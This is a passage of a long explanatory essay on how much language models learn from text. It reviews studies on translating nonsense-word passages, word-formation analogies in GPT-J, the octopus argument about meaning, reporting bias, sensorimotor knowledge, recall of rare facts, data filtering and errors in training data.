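| a one-year extension for $12 million | a stauce-weash thilm for $12 proose | a one-year deal for $12 million |

Gemini probably inferred the sport from the numbers. Reports on a football player often give his catches and then his yards, and 884 yards from 88 catches is a plausible ten yards each. In a football report, "the Phlal" is probably a team and "$12 proose" is probably a contract. But the text didn't identify the team, and Gemini's guess was wrong. Gemini also replaced mediocrity with steady growth, which reverses the writer's complaint that the player had only one good year.

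Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas explain such results with patterns that Adele Goldberg calls constructions. These patterns range from idioms such as "kick the bucket" to templates such as subject, verb, object, object, as in "Mike showed Astrid a picture". Even a general template carries some meaning. In the nonsense text, a team is "blything him a stauce-weash thilm", and this template usually describes someone giving, showing or offering something to someone.

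Several constructions together can show what a sentence means, though one alone rarely does. On its own, "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" could describe almost anything a man might do to an object. Earlier in the passage, a woman "ghunged up a staught zawk, and thwuiffed down", and the man's zawk ends up "plonge to hers". These clues fit a chair, which people pull up, sit down on and put next to another. Given the whole passage, which came from an unpublished text, models translated the sentence as "He dragged a spare chair".

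### One restored word

The other main example is a Reddit post from someone in the Netherlands asking whether ontbijtspek, literally "breakfast bacon", is safe to eat raw. The poster and their wife had bought some because it was next to the sandwich meats, and tasted it before translating the label. Sources in English and Dutch disagreed about whether to cook it. The label described it as smoked but also gave the instruction "heat thoroughly".

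OpenAI's o3 translated the nonsense version as a question about whether MSG, a flavour enhancer, is safe to eat in the United States. In its translation, a couple find the MSG among the stir-fry seasonings in a Chinese grocery, taste a pinch, then read the label and find contradictory advice online.

The translation is wrong about the food, but it is a decent analogy. MSG corresponds to the bacon, and the seasonings correspond to the sandwich meats. But this task was easier than comparing compost with a bomb, because the nonsense text already gave the events in order and o3 only had to fill the gaps consistently.

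Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas then replaced "Splud" with the original word, "Netherlands". The model's translation was now about rookvlees, a Dutch smoked beef, which the couple found among the sandwich meats and looked up in both English and Dutch. Restoring one place name had changed the model's guesses about the food, shop and languages. The researchers say the only substantive difference from the original is that the meat is beef instead of pork. But the translation also omits the instruction to heat the meat, which is important in a question about eating it raw.

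### Learning Gostakian by playing

A model can also work out invented words by using them. In 1903, the schoolmaster Andrew Ingraham pointed out that you can learn quite a lot from "The gostak distims the doshes", such as that doshes can be counted and that a gostak can distim them. The 2001 text adventure game *The Gostak* builds on his sentence. The player explores a place described in English grammar with an invented vocabulary and has to type commands in the same language.

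Without web access, models couldn't define the game's words until they had played it. After ten minutes of play, one model correctly defined "dape" as a valid command. (The game answers failed commands with "That's not a dape I recognise.") Some of its other definitions were too vague to check, such as "to interact with or trigger something" for "leil". Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas print six of the model's commands, three of which the game rejected, but don't give a score. The game is therefore anecdotal evidence, and weaker than the translations.

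### The larger test

The January 2026 paper presents its translations as illustrations. It also plots similarity scores for 150 other passages, but leaves the analysis to a later, full report. Lupyan and Yang (2026) provide much of that report in *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*. They took 50 passages each from podcasts, screenplays and fiction, and had GPT-5.1 translate nonsense versions of them. They then used another OpenAI model to turn each original and its translation into vectors, and measured how similar the two vectors were, with 1 meaning identical.

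The average similarity was 0.59, but only 0.43 when each translation was compared with a different passage of the same genre. So the translations recovered something specific to each passage, beyond what pieces of fiction or podcasts have in common.

It is hard to tell from the scores how much of the original meaning the models recovered. For a sentence about an old mare grazing on a sunny hillside, more context raised the translation's score from 0.37 to 0.64, but the higher-scoring translation was about a young person playing by a path. The average score falls in the middle of the scale, where Lupyan and Yang acknowledge that a translation with the right gist and wrong details can score the same as one with the wrong gist and some correct details.

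Recall explains some of the best results. The model scored highest, 0.99, on a passage from *Great Expectations*, which it had certainly seen. To measure the effect of such exposure, Lupyan and Yang compared nine unpublished student essays with online texts on the same topics. The essays averaged 0.61 and the online texts 0.69. This difference wasn't statistically significant, but a test with only nine pairs could easily miss a real effect.

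This comparison rules out memory of the essays but not of their subjects. One essay introduces a film character, Chow Mo-wan, who moves into an apartment with his spouse. The translation introduces "a man, Chow", who moves into an apartment with his wife. The model couldn't have inferred the name from sentence structure. Chow Mo-wan is the hero of Wong Kar-wai's *In the Mood for Love*, so the model probably recognised the film from other descriptions of its plot. Recognising the plot without its content words is still impressive, but it involves both inference and recall.

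Lupyan and Yang also found that removing punctuation, prepositions, or capitals and numerals made the translations worse. Replacing every content word with "BLANK" didn't make them worse on average, although it made the results more variable. This is surprising because the blanks hid which words were repeated, such as "zawk" in the passage about the chairs. The function words and endings must carry much of the information. Models translated "my BLANK and I" in one passage as "my partner and I" or "my spouse and I", while in a passage about training a dog they could translate "BLANK" as "dog".

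Only models with reasoning training did well. Ordinary chat models did badly, and base models, which have had only pretraining, couldn't do the task at all, perhaps partly because they haven't learned to follow instructions. Lupyan and Yang haven't yet published the full comparison. As with the ARC puzzles, the successes don't show what next-token prediction achieves without reasoning training.

People find these texts baffling but can work out some of the meaning. In an earlier study by Lupyan and a colleague, adults read a children's story of about 600 words with many of its words replaced. Afterwards, 38% correctly chose "an insect" as the meaning of "stronk", which stood for "cricket". None of the people who hadn't read the story chose that answer.

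### Nouns from invented adjectives

English turns adjectives into nouns by adding "-ity" or "-ness". Adjectives ending in "-able" nearly always take "-ity" and those ending in "-ish" take "-ness", but those ending in "-ive" or "-ous" vary, so the invented adjective "cormasive" could become "cormasivity" or "cormasiveness". Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, used this variation to test whether a model follows rules or relies on similar words that it remembers.

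The researchers made up 50 adjectives with each ending and gave them to GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters. Its training text is public, so they could check that neither the adjectives nor their possible nouns appeared in it. They used 12 prompts and recorded which noun GPT-J assigned the higher probability.

They then trained two much simpler programs on pairs of real adjectives and nouns from the same text. One program finds rules and applies the most reliable one that fits. The other stores every example and adds up the support for each ending from similar words:

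$$\text{support for -ness} = \sum_{w} n_w\, s(x,w)$$

Here $x$ is the invented adjective, $w$ runs over the stored adjectives that take "-ness", and $s$ is how similar $x$ and $w$ sound. The weight $n_w$ is either 1, so that each word counts once, or the number of times the noun formed from $w$ appears in the text.

The invented adjective "pepulative" shows the difference. The rule program chose "-ity", because adjectives ending in "-tive" usually take it. Of the nouns in the text formed from real adjectives ending in "-lative", 88 end in "-ity" and 27 in "-ness". But "manipulative" is especially similar to "pepulative", and "manipulativeness" appears 1,544 times, compared with 26 for "manipulativity". The example program therefore chose "-ity" when it counted each word once, but chose "-ness", as GPT-J did, when it counted every occurrence.

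For "-able" and "-ish", the two programs made identical predictions, so those endings couldn't separate them. For the other two endings, Hofmann and colleagues compared the programs with GPT-J and with the majority choice of 22 native English speakers:

| | Agrees with GPT-J: -ive | -ous | Agrees with people: -ive | -ous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, each word counts once | 66% | 66% | 72% | 56% |
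| Rules, every occurrence counts | 66% | 61% | 68% | 52% |
| Examples, each word counts once | 62% | 61% | 76% | 64% |
| Examples, every occurrence counts | 69% | 70% | 70% | 52% |
| GPT-J | – | – | 63% | 50% |
| GPT-4 | – | – | 44% | 40% |

The example program that counted every occurrence matched GPT-J best, but its lead over the best rule program was small and, for "-ive", not statistically significant. When each word counted once, the rule program matched GPT-J better than the example program. The result therefore depends as much on whether the program counts repeated occurrences of a word as on whether it stores examples.

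Hofmann and colleagues found more evidence in almost 49,000 real adjectives. For about 90% of them, GPT-J preferred the noun that was more common in its training text. It was also more confident about common nouns than rare ones, even for regular endings such as "-less". If GPT-J built regular nouns by rule and didn't store them, their frequency shouldn't matter. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that it doesn't use rules for any of these endings. But a network could store "selfishness" from its training text and still have a general rule for new words such as "friquish".

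People's choices were best matched by counting each word once, which gives a common word no more influence than a rare one. GPT-J and GPT-4 gave common words more weight, and GPT-4 did no better than chance at predicting people's choices for the irregular endings. A likely reason is that the training penalty is added up over every token, so predicting common words well reduces it more. *MORFES* (2026), a test of Modern Greek word endings, cites earlier evidence that models asked to inflect an invented word tend to give the form of a common real word instead.

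### Two meanings of "abstract"

Janet Pierrehumbert, the study's senior author, says in the University of Oxford's *Like humans, ChatGPT favours examples and ‘memories’* that language models "do not think as abstractly as humans do". Lupyan and Yang say that models clearly perform "highly abstract pattern-matching". These statements are compatible because "abstract" means something different in each.

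In the translations, a pattern is abstract if it still applies when all the content words change. Pierrehumbert argues that people generalise over words themselves, not just over their individual occurrences. A model can do well on the translations and still be poor at this second kind of abstraction. For example, it might recognise the football article because its structure is similar to that of thousands of remembered match reports. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas describe something close to this when they say that models match a text's structural "fingerprint".

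In the adjective study, "analogy" means choosing a form because similar-sounding words have it. That is almost the opposite of matching a heap with a bomb by the roles of their parts, so GPT-J's reliance on "manipulativeness" is little evidence about whether models can draw distant analogies. The study also had to use endings for which English has no reliable rule. Similar words are a sensible guide for those endings, and a model that relies on them there may still follow a rule elsewhere.

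Models can follow unfamiliar rules when a prompt explains them. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to GPT-4o and several open models without showing examples. The rules went against common English patterns, but in initial results, for most rules, most models moved towards the required output, and some translations were exactly right.

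It is harder to tell from a model's behaviour whether it has learned a general category or stored many separate cases. In an earlier study, GPT-2 began to distinguish verbs of giving from verbs of motion before it distinguished verbs within each class, which suggested that it learned the abstract classes first. In *Exemplars in Disguise*, Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026) simulated a learner that kept a separate record for every verb and had no classes. By the same measure, it seemed to learn the classes first in 85% of runs. They argue that the distinction between general categories and stored cases may not be well defined in a neural network, where the same weights hold both.

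A more demanding test uses an invented verb with no plausible meaning. Wilson and Frank (2026), in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, taught people and models such a verb through active sentences like "The ___ has always blorked the ___". White things filled the first blank and red things the second, a combination that fits no known English verb. People then placed the nouns correctly in the passive, "The ___ has always been blorked by the ___", about as accurately as in the active. The models did much worse in the passive. They succeeded only when the nouns suggested a familiar meaning, such as when people filled the first blank of the active sentence and drinks the second.

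By this standard, the models' grammar was less abstract than people's, because it still depended on what the words could mean. But the models were small, with at most 2.8 billion parameters, and learned the verb through fine-tuning, so their failure may resemble the reversal curse, which affects facts learned in training but not facts in the prompt. Putting the "blorked" sentences in a large model's prompt would show whether it lacks the abstract rule or only fails to apply it to what it learns in training.

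## What training text leaves out

A model can know about the made-up verb "blorking" only what it can learn from sentences that use it. But people use real words to talk about things outside the text, such as coconuts and bears. So the claim that models learn about the world "as far as the text reveals it" depends on whether text can reveal what words mean at all, and on how much people leave unwritten.

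### The octopus on the cable

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argue that nobody could learn meaning from text alone. In their thought experiment, two people, A and B, live on separate desert islands and telegraph each other through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

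"Climbing towards NLU" describes an octopus that taps the cable between two stranded islanders, A and B, learns the patterns in their messages, and starts answering A in B's place. The octopus can manage small talk. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it can get by with "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with actual bears and sticks.

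Bender and Koller define meaning as a set of pairs $(e, i)$, where $e$ is an expression and $i$ is what a speaker intends to communicate with it:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

For "Open the window!", the speaker's intent $i$ concerns a real window in the room. Understanding the expression $e$ means working out $i$ from it, but the octopus only ever sees $e$.

The argument rests on defining meaning as a connection between language and something outside it, and on the claim that text alone contains too little evidence of this connection for any learner to recover it.

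The bear story also implies that a system trained only on text couldn't give A useful advice. GPT-2 did fail when Bender and Koller gave it A's question, replying "You're not going to get away with this!" But current chatbots give sensible advice about bears. They were trained on far more useful text than two islanders' telegrams, including descriptions of bears, sticks and weapons. Bender and Koller anticipated the objection that more text would help, and answered that people constantly have new things to say, so the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many replies. But a network doesn't have to memorise replies, since networks have completed strings from nested grammars that they hadn't seen before.

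Good advice about bears still doesn't refute the definition. Bender and Koller suggest that if models trained on separate texts in two languages learned to translate as well as models trained on matched sentences, accurate translation might not require understanding. They could say the same about any task that involves only text, including giving advice about bears.

Their argument is also narrower than people often assume. They exempt systems that learn from text paired with images, or from pairs of sentences labeled with how the two are related. Most current chatbots accept images and have been trained on human feedback, so the argument applies to pretraining on text and not directly to the finished chatbots.

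### What a learner can get from assertions

Bender and Koller similarly argue that a model trained on all the Java programs on GitHub, but never shown their output, couldn't learn to run one. They concede that some code contains clues, such as the test "x = 3; assert x == 3", which states that two expressions have the same value.

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, worked out how much a learner could get from assertions about which expressions are equal. Their idealised learner can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, and it always gets a true answer. It succeeds if it can represent every expression in a way that shows which ones are equal in any given context.

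This is possible if each expression has the same value wherever it appears, a property called strong transparency, which ordinary arithmetic has. To represent "2+6", the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and queries each until it finds one with the same value, which is "8". Starting from "5+3" also leads to "8", so the learner can tell that the two sums are equal. It can identify every equality this way without any information about what eight objects look like.

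The method can fail when an expression's value depends on context. Suppose a program checks whether $n$ is less than a hidden number $M$, which might be infinite. The learner has to find out whether this check always gives the same result as "True". If the learner asks about values of $n$ up to 1,000 and they all come out true, $M$ could be infinite or 1,001, and the same doubt remains however many values it asks about.

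This proof sets a very high standard, because the learner has to be right for every possible $n$. If $n$ can't exceed a million, about 20 questions are enough, since each one can halve the range. A learner who could run the program but not look up $M$ would also fail, so the problem is partly that any learner has only finite evidence. Merrill and colleagues say they haven't proved anything about natural languages, though they expect a similar result to hold. English is not transparent, since words such as "she" and "here" refer to different things depending on context. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) supports the connection with an experiment on trained models. When the researchers removed transparency from an artificial logic language and kept everything else the same, the models became much worse at reproducing its meanings.

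### Learning from what people don't say

Ordinary text seldom asserts that two expressions are equal, but what writers choose to say also carries information. Few people would write "I have two cats. I have a cat," because the second sentence follows from the first and adds nothing. If writers never said anything redundant, a model could use the sentences they leave out to detect which statements follow from others.

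Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved a version of this. They assumed a model that predicts perfectly and writers who follow the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of communication, such as being informative. For two sentences $x$ and $y$, their score is approximately

$$\hat E(x,y) \approx \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid y)$$

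If the score is near zero, writing $y$ after $x$ is about as redundant as writing $y$ twice, which suggests that $y$ follows from $x$.

*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested the score with models from GPT-2 to Llama 2. The score distinguished sentences that followed from those that didn't, well above chance, and generally did so better in models that were better at predicting text. However, on the broad collections of sentence pairs, sentences that followed were more probable than the others, although in theory they should be less probable.

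The explanation seems to be that people repeat themselves much more than the theory allows. Merrill and colleagues found that at least 0.24% of sentences in Wikipedia and 1.88% in a collection of news articles followed from the five sentences before them. They estimate that writers who avoided redundancy would produce fewer than one such sentence in 10,000. People restate points to explain them or sum up.

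The reversed result is harder to interpret as knowledge of meaning, because a sentence that follows from a passage often shares words with it, and that overlap alone could make the sentence more probable. The researchers compared the score with one based on sentence length, but that doesn't rule out the effect of shared words. The original direction did work better for sentences joined by "and" or "or", so the theory may be right about some constructions.

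### Meaning as relations between concepts

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the octopus argument's definition of meaning. They note that "justice" has meaning although you can't point to it, and so does "perpetual motion machine", although no such machine can exist.

They make the same case for a "postage stamp". You can picture a typical one, but you would also accept stamps you have never seen, such as one made of clear glass, one larger than a house, or a chemical that intelligent ants put on their letters. On their view, something is a stamp mainly because of its role. You pay for it and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. When credit cards appeared, nobody had to be taught that a card could buy stamps, because people already connected stamps with payment.

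Philosophers call this conceptual role theory. If it is right, the arithmetic learner that knows only which sums are equal has a good part of the meaning of "8". Piantadosi and Hill compare the octopus, which doesn't know what a coconut looks like, to a person who doesn't know that water is H₂O. Both lack part of a concept, and Piantadosi and Hill treat reference to the world as one optional part.

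Their reply also needs two premises: that relations between concepts make up most of meaning, and that training on text gives a model's internal states the right relations. The first premise is philosophical. Piantadosi and Hill consider the second an empirical question that can be answered only by examining a model's internal states. They are optimistic because human thought produced the text, and they compare learning from it to working out gravity from the moon's movements. But a transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained on orbits predicted them almost perfectly without learning gravity, which makes the comparison less reassuring.

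Other philosophers reject the reply itself. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) accepts that conceptual role theory fits logical words best, because a word such as "and" doesn't refer to anything in the world. But it argues that even "and" is meaningless when a language model produces it.

Reference may not require direct contact with the world. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), most philosophers of language think that people often refer to things through a history of other people's usage. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that you can talk about the mathematician Peano without having met him, because you belong to a community that has long used his name. Models trained on that community's writing might gain the same ability. This assumes that learning from a community's text is enough to take part in its practice of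 referring, which is close to what Bender and Koller deny.

In a 2022 survey of language-technology researchers, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. Researchers on both sides could accept the same experimental results and still disagree about what "understand" means. But even on Piantadosi and Hill's view, a model can learn only relations that leave some trace in the text.

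### Green bananas

People rarely write that a banana is yellow, because their readers already know. They are more likely to mention its colour when it is green, since that affects whether you can eat it. Researchers use the term "reporting bias" for this tendency to leave out what is obvious. A model that only counted the colour words near "banana" could overestimate how many bananas are green, even if every sentence in its training text were true.

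*The World of an Octopus* (2021) measured this bias by comparing models' estimates of objects' colours with people's judgements and with the colours that text mentions. The models' estimates were closer to the text than to people's judgements. The models also amplified the bias, by about 5% on average for objects with one typical colour and 6% for objects with a few. They did worst on objects with one typical colour, which makes sense because people have the least reason to mention the colour of those objects.

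These models are far smaller than current ones. A larger model trained on more text has more chances to learn a banana's colour indirectly, such as from a raincoat described as "banana yellow" or advice to wait until the fruit turns from green to yellow. The result shows that reporting bias can mislead a model, but it is weak evidence of how often current models are misled.

Models can learn a lot about colours despite the bias. Piantadosi and Hill cite 2021 studies in which a model trained on text recovered much of the relationships between colours, and a few examples were enough to match a model's arrangement of colours to the real one. A model could therefore represent orange as between red and yellow and still get the colour of a typical banana wrong.

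### Smell, touch and movement

Text is even less likely to describe how a flower feels to handle than to mention its colour. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models know about such things by comparing models' ratings of about 4,400 words with people's. Some ratings were of general qualities, such as how pleasant or concrete a word is. Others were of how much people experience what the word refers to through each of six senses, or through actions with five parts of the body.

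Models did best on the general qualities. For pleasantness, the rank correlation with people's average ratings was 0.93 for GPT-4, 0.90 for GPT-3.5, 0.87 for Gemini and 0.78 for PaLM, an older Google model. GPT-4 also reached 0.93 for concreteness. Its correlations were lower even for two physical qualities it handled well, touch (0.76) and actions with the hand or arm (0.66).

People disagree with each other too, so the researchers also compared each model with individual people. This table counts the qualities for which they found no evidence that a model agreed with a person less than two people agreed with each other:

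| Type of quality | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (7 qualities) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Senses (6) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Movement (5) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Xu and colleagues suggest that people may write less about movements than about sensations, or that learning about movement may depend more on having a body. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

GPT-4 and Gemini learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned only from text. To estimate the effect of images, the researchers measured how closely people's ratings for each quality were related to their ratings for vision. Imageability, or how easy something is to picture, was closely related (0.69), and taste was unrelated (0.01). The more closely a quality was related to vision, the more GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5. This relationship accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's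 improvement over GPT-3.5, but only 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM.

Images are a plausible cause of GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, but the two models also differed in many other ways. In the comparison with individuals, GPT-4 also improved greatly on taste, which pictures can't convey. The researchers report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4, so better learning from text could explain at least part of the improvement.

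Low scores don't always mean the knowledge is missing. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, gave similar questions to GPT-4o-mini. Its vision ratings correlated at −0.08 with people's, although the model accepts images. The researchers then fine-tuned it on people's ratings and tested how well it captured which words name things that people experience in similar ways, such as "pasta" and "noodles". Its match with people rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the score for English words to 0.58, so the model hadn't just memorised English ratings.

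A few thousand ratings can't teach a model what all the words that weren't rated feel like, so it's likely that GPT-4o-mini had already learned much of what it needed and that fine-tuning taught it how to use the scale. But fine-tuning on questions and answers instead of ratings helped much less, which suggests that the training didn't give the model a general sense of the physical world.

Newer models show a similar gap between what they know and what they volunteer. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list what came to mind for abstract words such as "justice". They sorted the answers into categories, such as emotions, social situations and word associations, and compared how often models and people used each category for each word. Models gave more word associations than people did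 and fewer emotions and inner states. The best model's correlation with people was 0.37, whereas two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97.

When the researchers asked models to rate how strongly 751 nouns were related to qualities such as colour, emotion and morality, the best correlation was 0.76, against about 0.89 between groups of people. Larger models did better on the ratings but not on the lists. The words in the first experiment were translations from a German study, so language could explain some of the difference there. But a second set of words gave almost the same result, with at most 0.33 for the models and 0.91 for people. Training text apparently contains much of what people associate with "justice", but models don't produce those associations the way people do.

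### Facts that few documents state

A minor politician's birthplace is easy to put into words, unlike the smell of a flower, but it is hard for a model to learn because perhaps only three web pages mention it.

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted, for each question, the training documents that mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer. Models with up to 176 billion parameters were more likely to answer correctly when there were more such documents. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the paper estimated that models would have to be many orders of magnitude larger to answer questions about them competitively. Letting models look up relevant documents reduced the problem.

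The number of documents that contain a fact reflects both how often it is repeated and how many ways it is worded. Using invented biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li found that varied wording makes a stored fact much easier to retrieve. Models also have limited storage, which is better used on facts that come up often.

Newer tests measure how much models can recall without a search engine. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) consists of 1,000 short questions, each with one indisputable answer. It is a cleaned-up version of an OpenAI test, with wrong and ambiguous questions removed. A model can answer or decline, and the score combines the share of all questions it gets right, $a$, with the share it gets right among those it attempts, $c$:

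$$F_1 = \frac{2ac}{a+c}$$

Suppose a model knows 500 of the answers and would guess wrongly on the rest:

| What the model does | Right overall | Right when attempted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Answers only the 500 it knows | 50% | 100% | 67% |
| Answers only the 100 it is surest of | 10% | 100% | 18% |

The score therefore rewards a model for identifying questions it can't answer, but not for refusing most questions. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a newer model, describes the test this way and notes that it often requires rare knowledge.

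When the test came out in September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score of the leading models. Models with search tools got nearly everything right, so the answers were available in text. The errors models made without search came from failing to store or retrieve those answers. Newer models may well recall more, but a high score from a system that can search the web is weak evidence of what it learned in training.

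*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes another test of recall, in which every answer must appear in Wikipedia. Since Wikipedia is a standard part of training data, a wrong answer probably means that the model was trained on the fact but didn't retain it in a usable form. The questions reflect what many users ask about, so they should be less obscure than a random sample of facts. But the test keeps only questions that are difficult for models, so a model's score isn't the share of popular facts it can recall.

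### Taking a subject out of the training text

Facts that appear often in training text also differ from rare ones in other ways. For example, capitals appear in more documents than villages do, but they are also easier to guess. A cleaner experiment is to train two models in the same way, except that one training set leaves out a whole subject. If only the model trained on the full text can answer questions about that subject, the missing documents must have made the difference.

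*Deep Ignorance* (2025) applies this approach to the safety of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. It mainly argues that filtering pretraining data builds safeguards that resist tampering. If a model learns dangerous information and is then trained to refuse questions about it, it still stores the information, so someone might undo the refusals with a little more training. A model whose training data left out the subject has much less information to recover.

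Resistance to tampering is also evidence about where a model's knowledge comes from. If a model could reconstruct a subject from everything else it had read, a little fine-tuning should bring the knowledge out. Resistance suggests that the model has to learn the subject almost from the beginning. How strongly it suggests this depends on how much fine-tuning the researchers allow, because enough text on a subject will eventually teach it to any model.

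Removing direct statements of a fact from training text does not always stop a model from learning it. The months still formed a circle in word vectors after Karkada and colleagues deleted the counts of how often they appeared together, and GPT-3.5 identified Paris from scattered distances. In both cases plenty of indirect evidence remained. Ordinary writing contains many clues about the calendar, whereas the details of a specialised laboratory method may appear in only a few papers. Filtering should therefore work best for specialised subjects and worst for facts that affect many other things people write about.

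### When the text is wrong

Text contains errors as well as leaving out information. Writers make mistakes and sometimes lie, whereas Merrill and colleagues assume in their proofs that every assertion is true.

The training penalty doesn't depend on whether a sentence is true. Suppose a bridge opened in 1932, and of 100 web pages that give the year, 90 have 1932 and 10 have 1923. A model that can't tell the pages apart gets the lowest penalty by giving 1932 a probability of 0.9 and 1923 a probability of 0.1. It will then give the right year if it always outputs the most probable answer, but the wrong year one time in ten if it picks answers according to their probabilities. If 60 of the pages gave 1923, the most probable answer would be wrong.

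The model can often tell the pages apart, though. If the wrong year appears mostly in carelessly written posts, the model can lower its penalty by learning to associate careless writing with that year. It might then give the right year when the prompt is well written and the wrong one when the prompt is full of spelling mistakes, even though it has the information to answer both correctly. Similarly, when Allen-Zhu and Li added errors to their artificial grammars, the networks learned to switch between correct and incorrect modes.

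Models correct errors best when the errors are independent. GPT-3.5 could identify Paris from inexact distances because the errors weren't all in the same direction. The average of 100 measurements with independent errors of a similar size is typically about ten times as accurate as a single measurement.

Copied errors don't cancel out in this way. If one website gets the bridge's year wrong and 50 others copy it, the mistake looks like a fact with 51 sources. A newspaper report of the opening ceremony could expose the mistake, but only if the model connects the report's date with the bridge's age. Models often fail to combine facts learned from separate documents.
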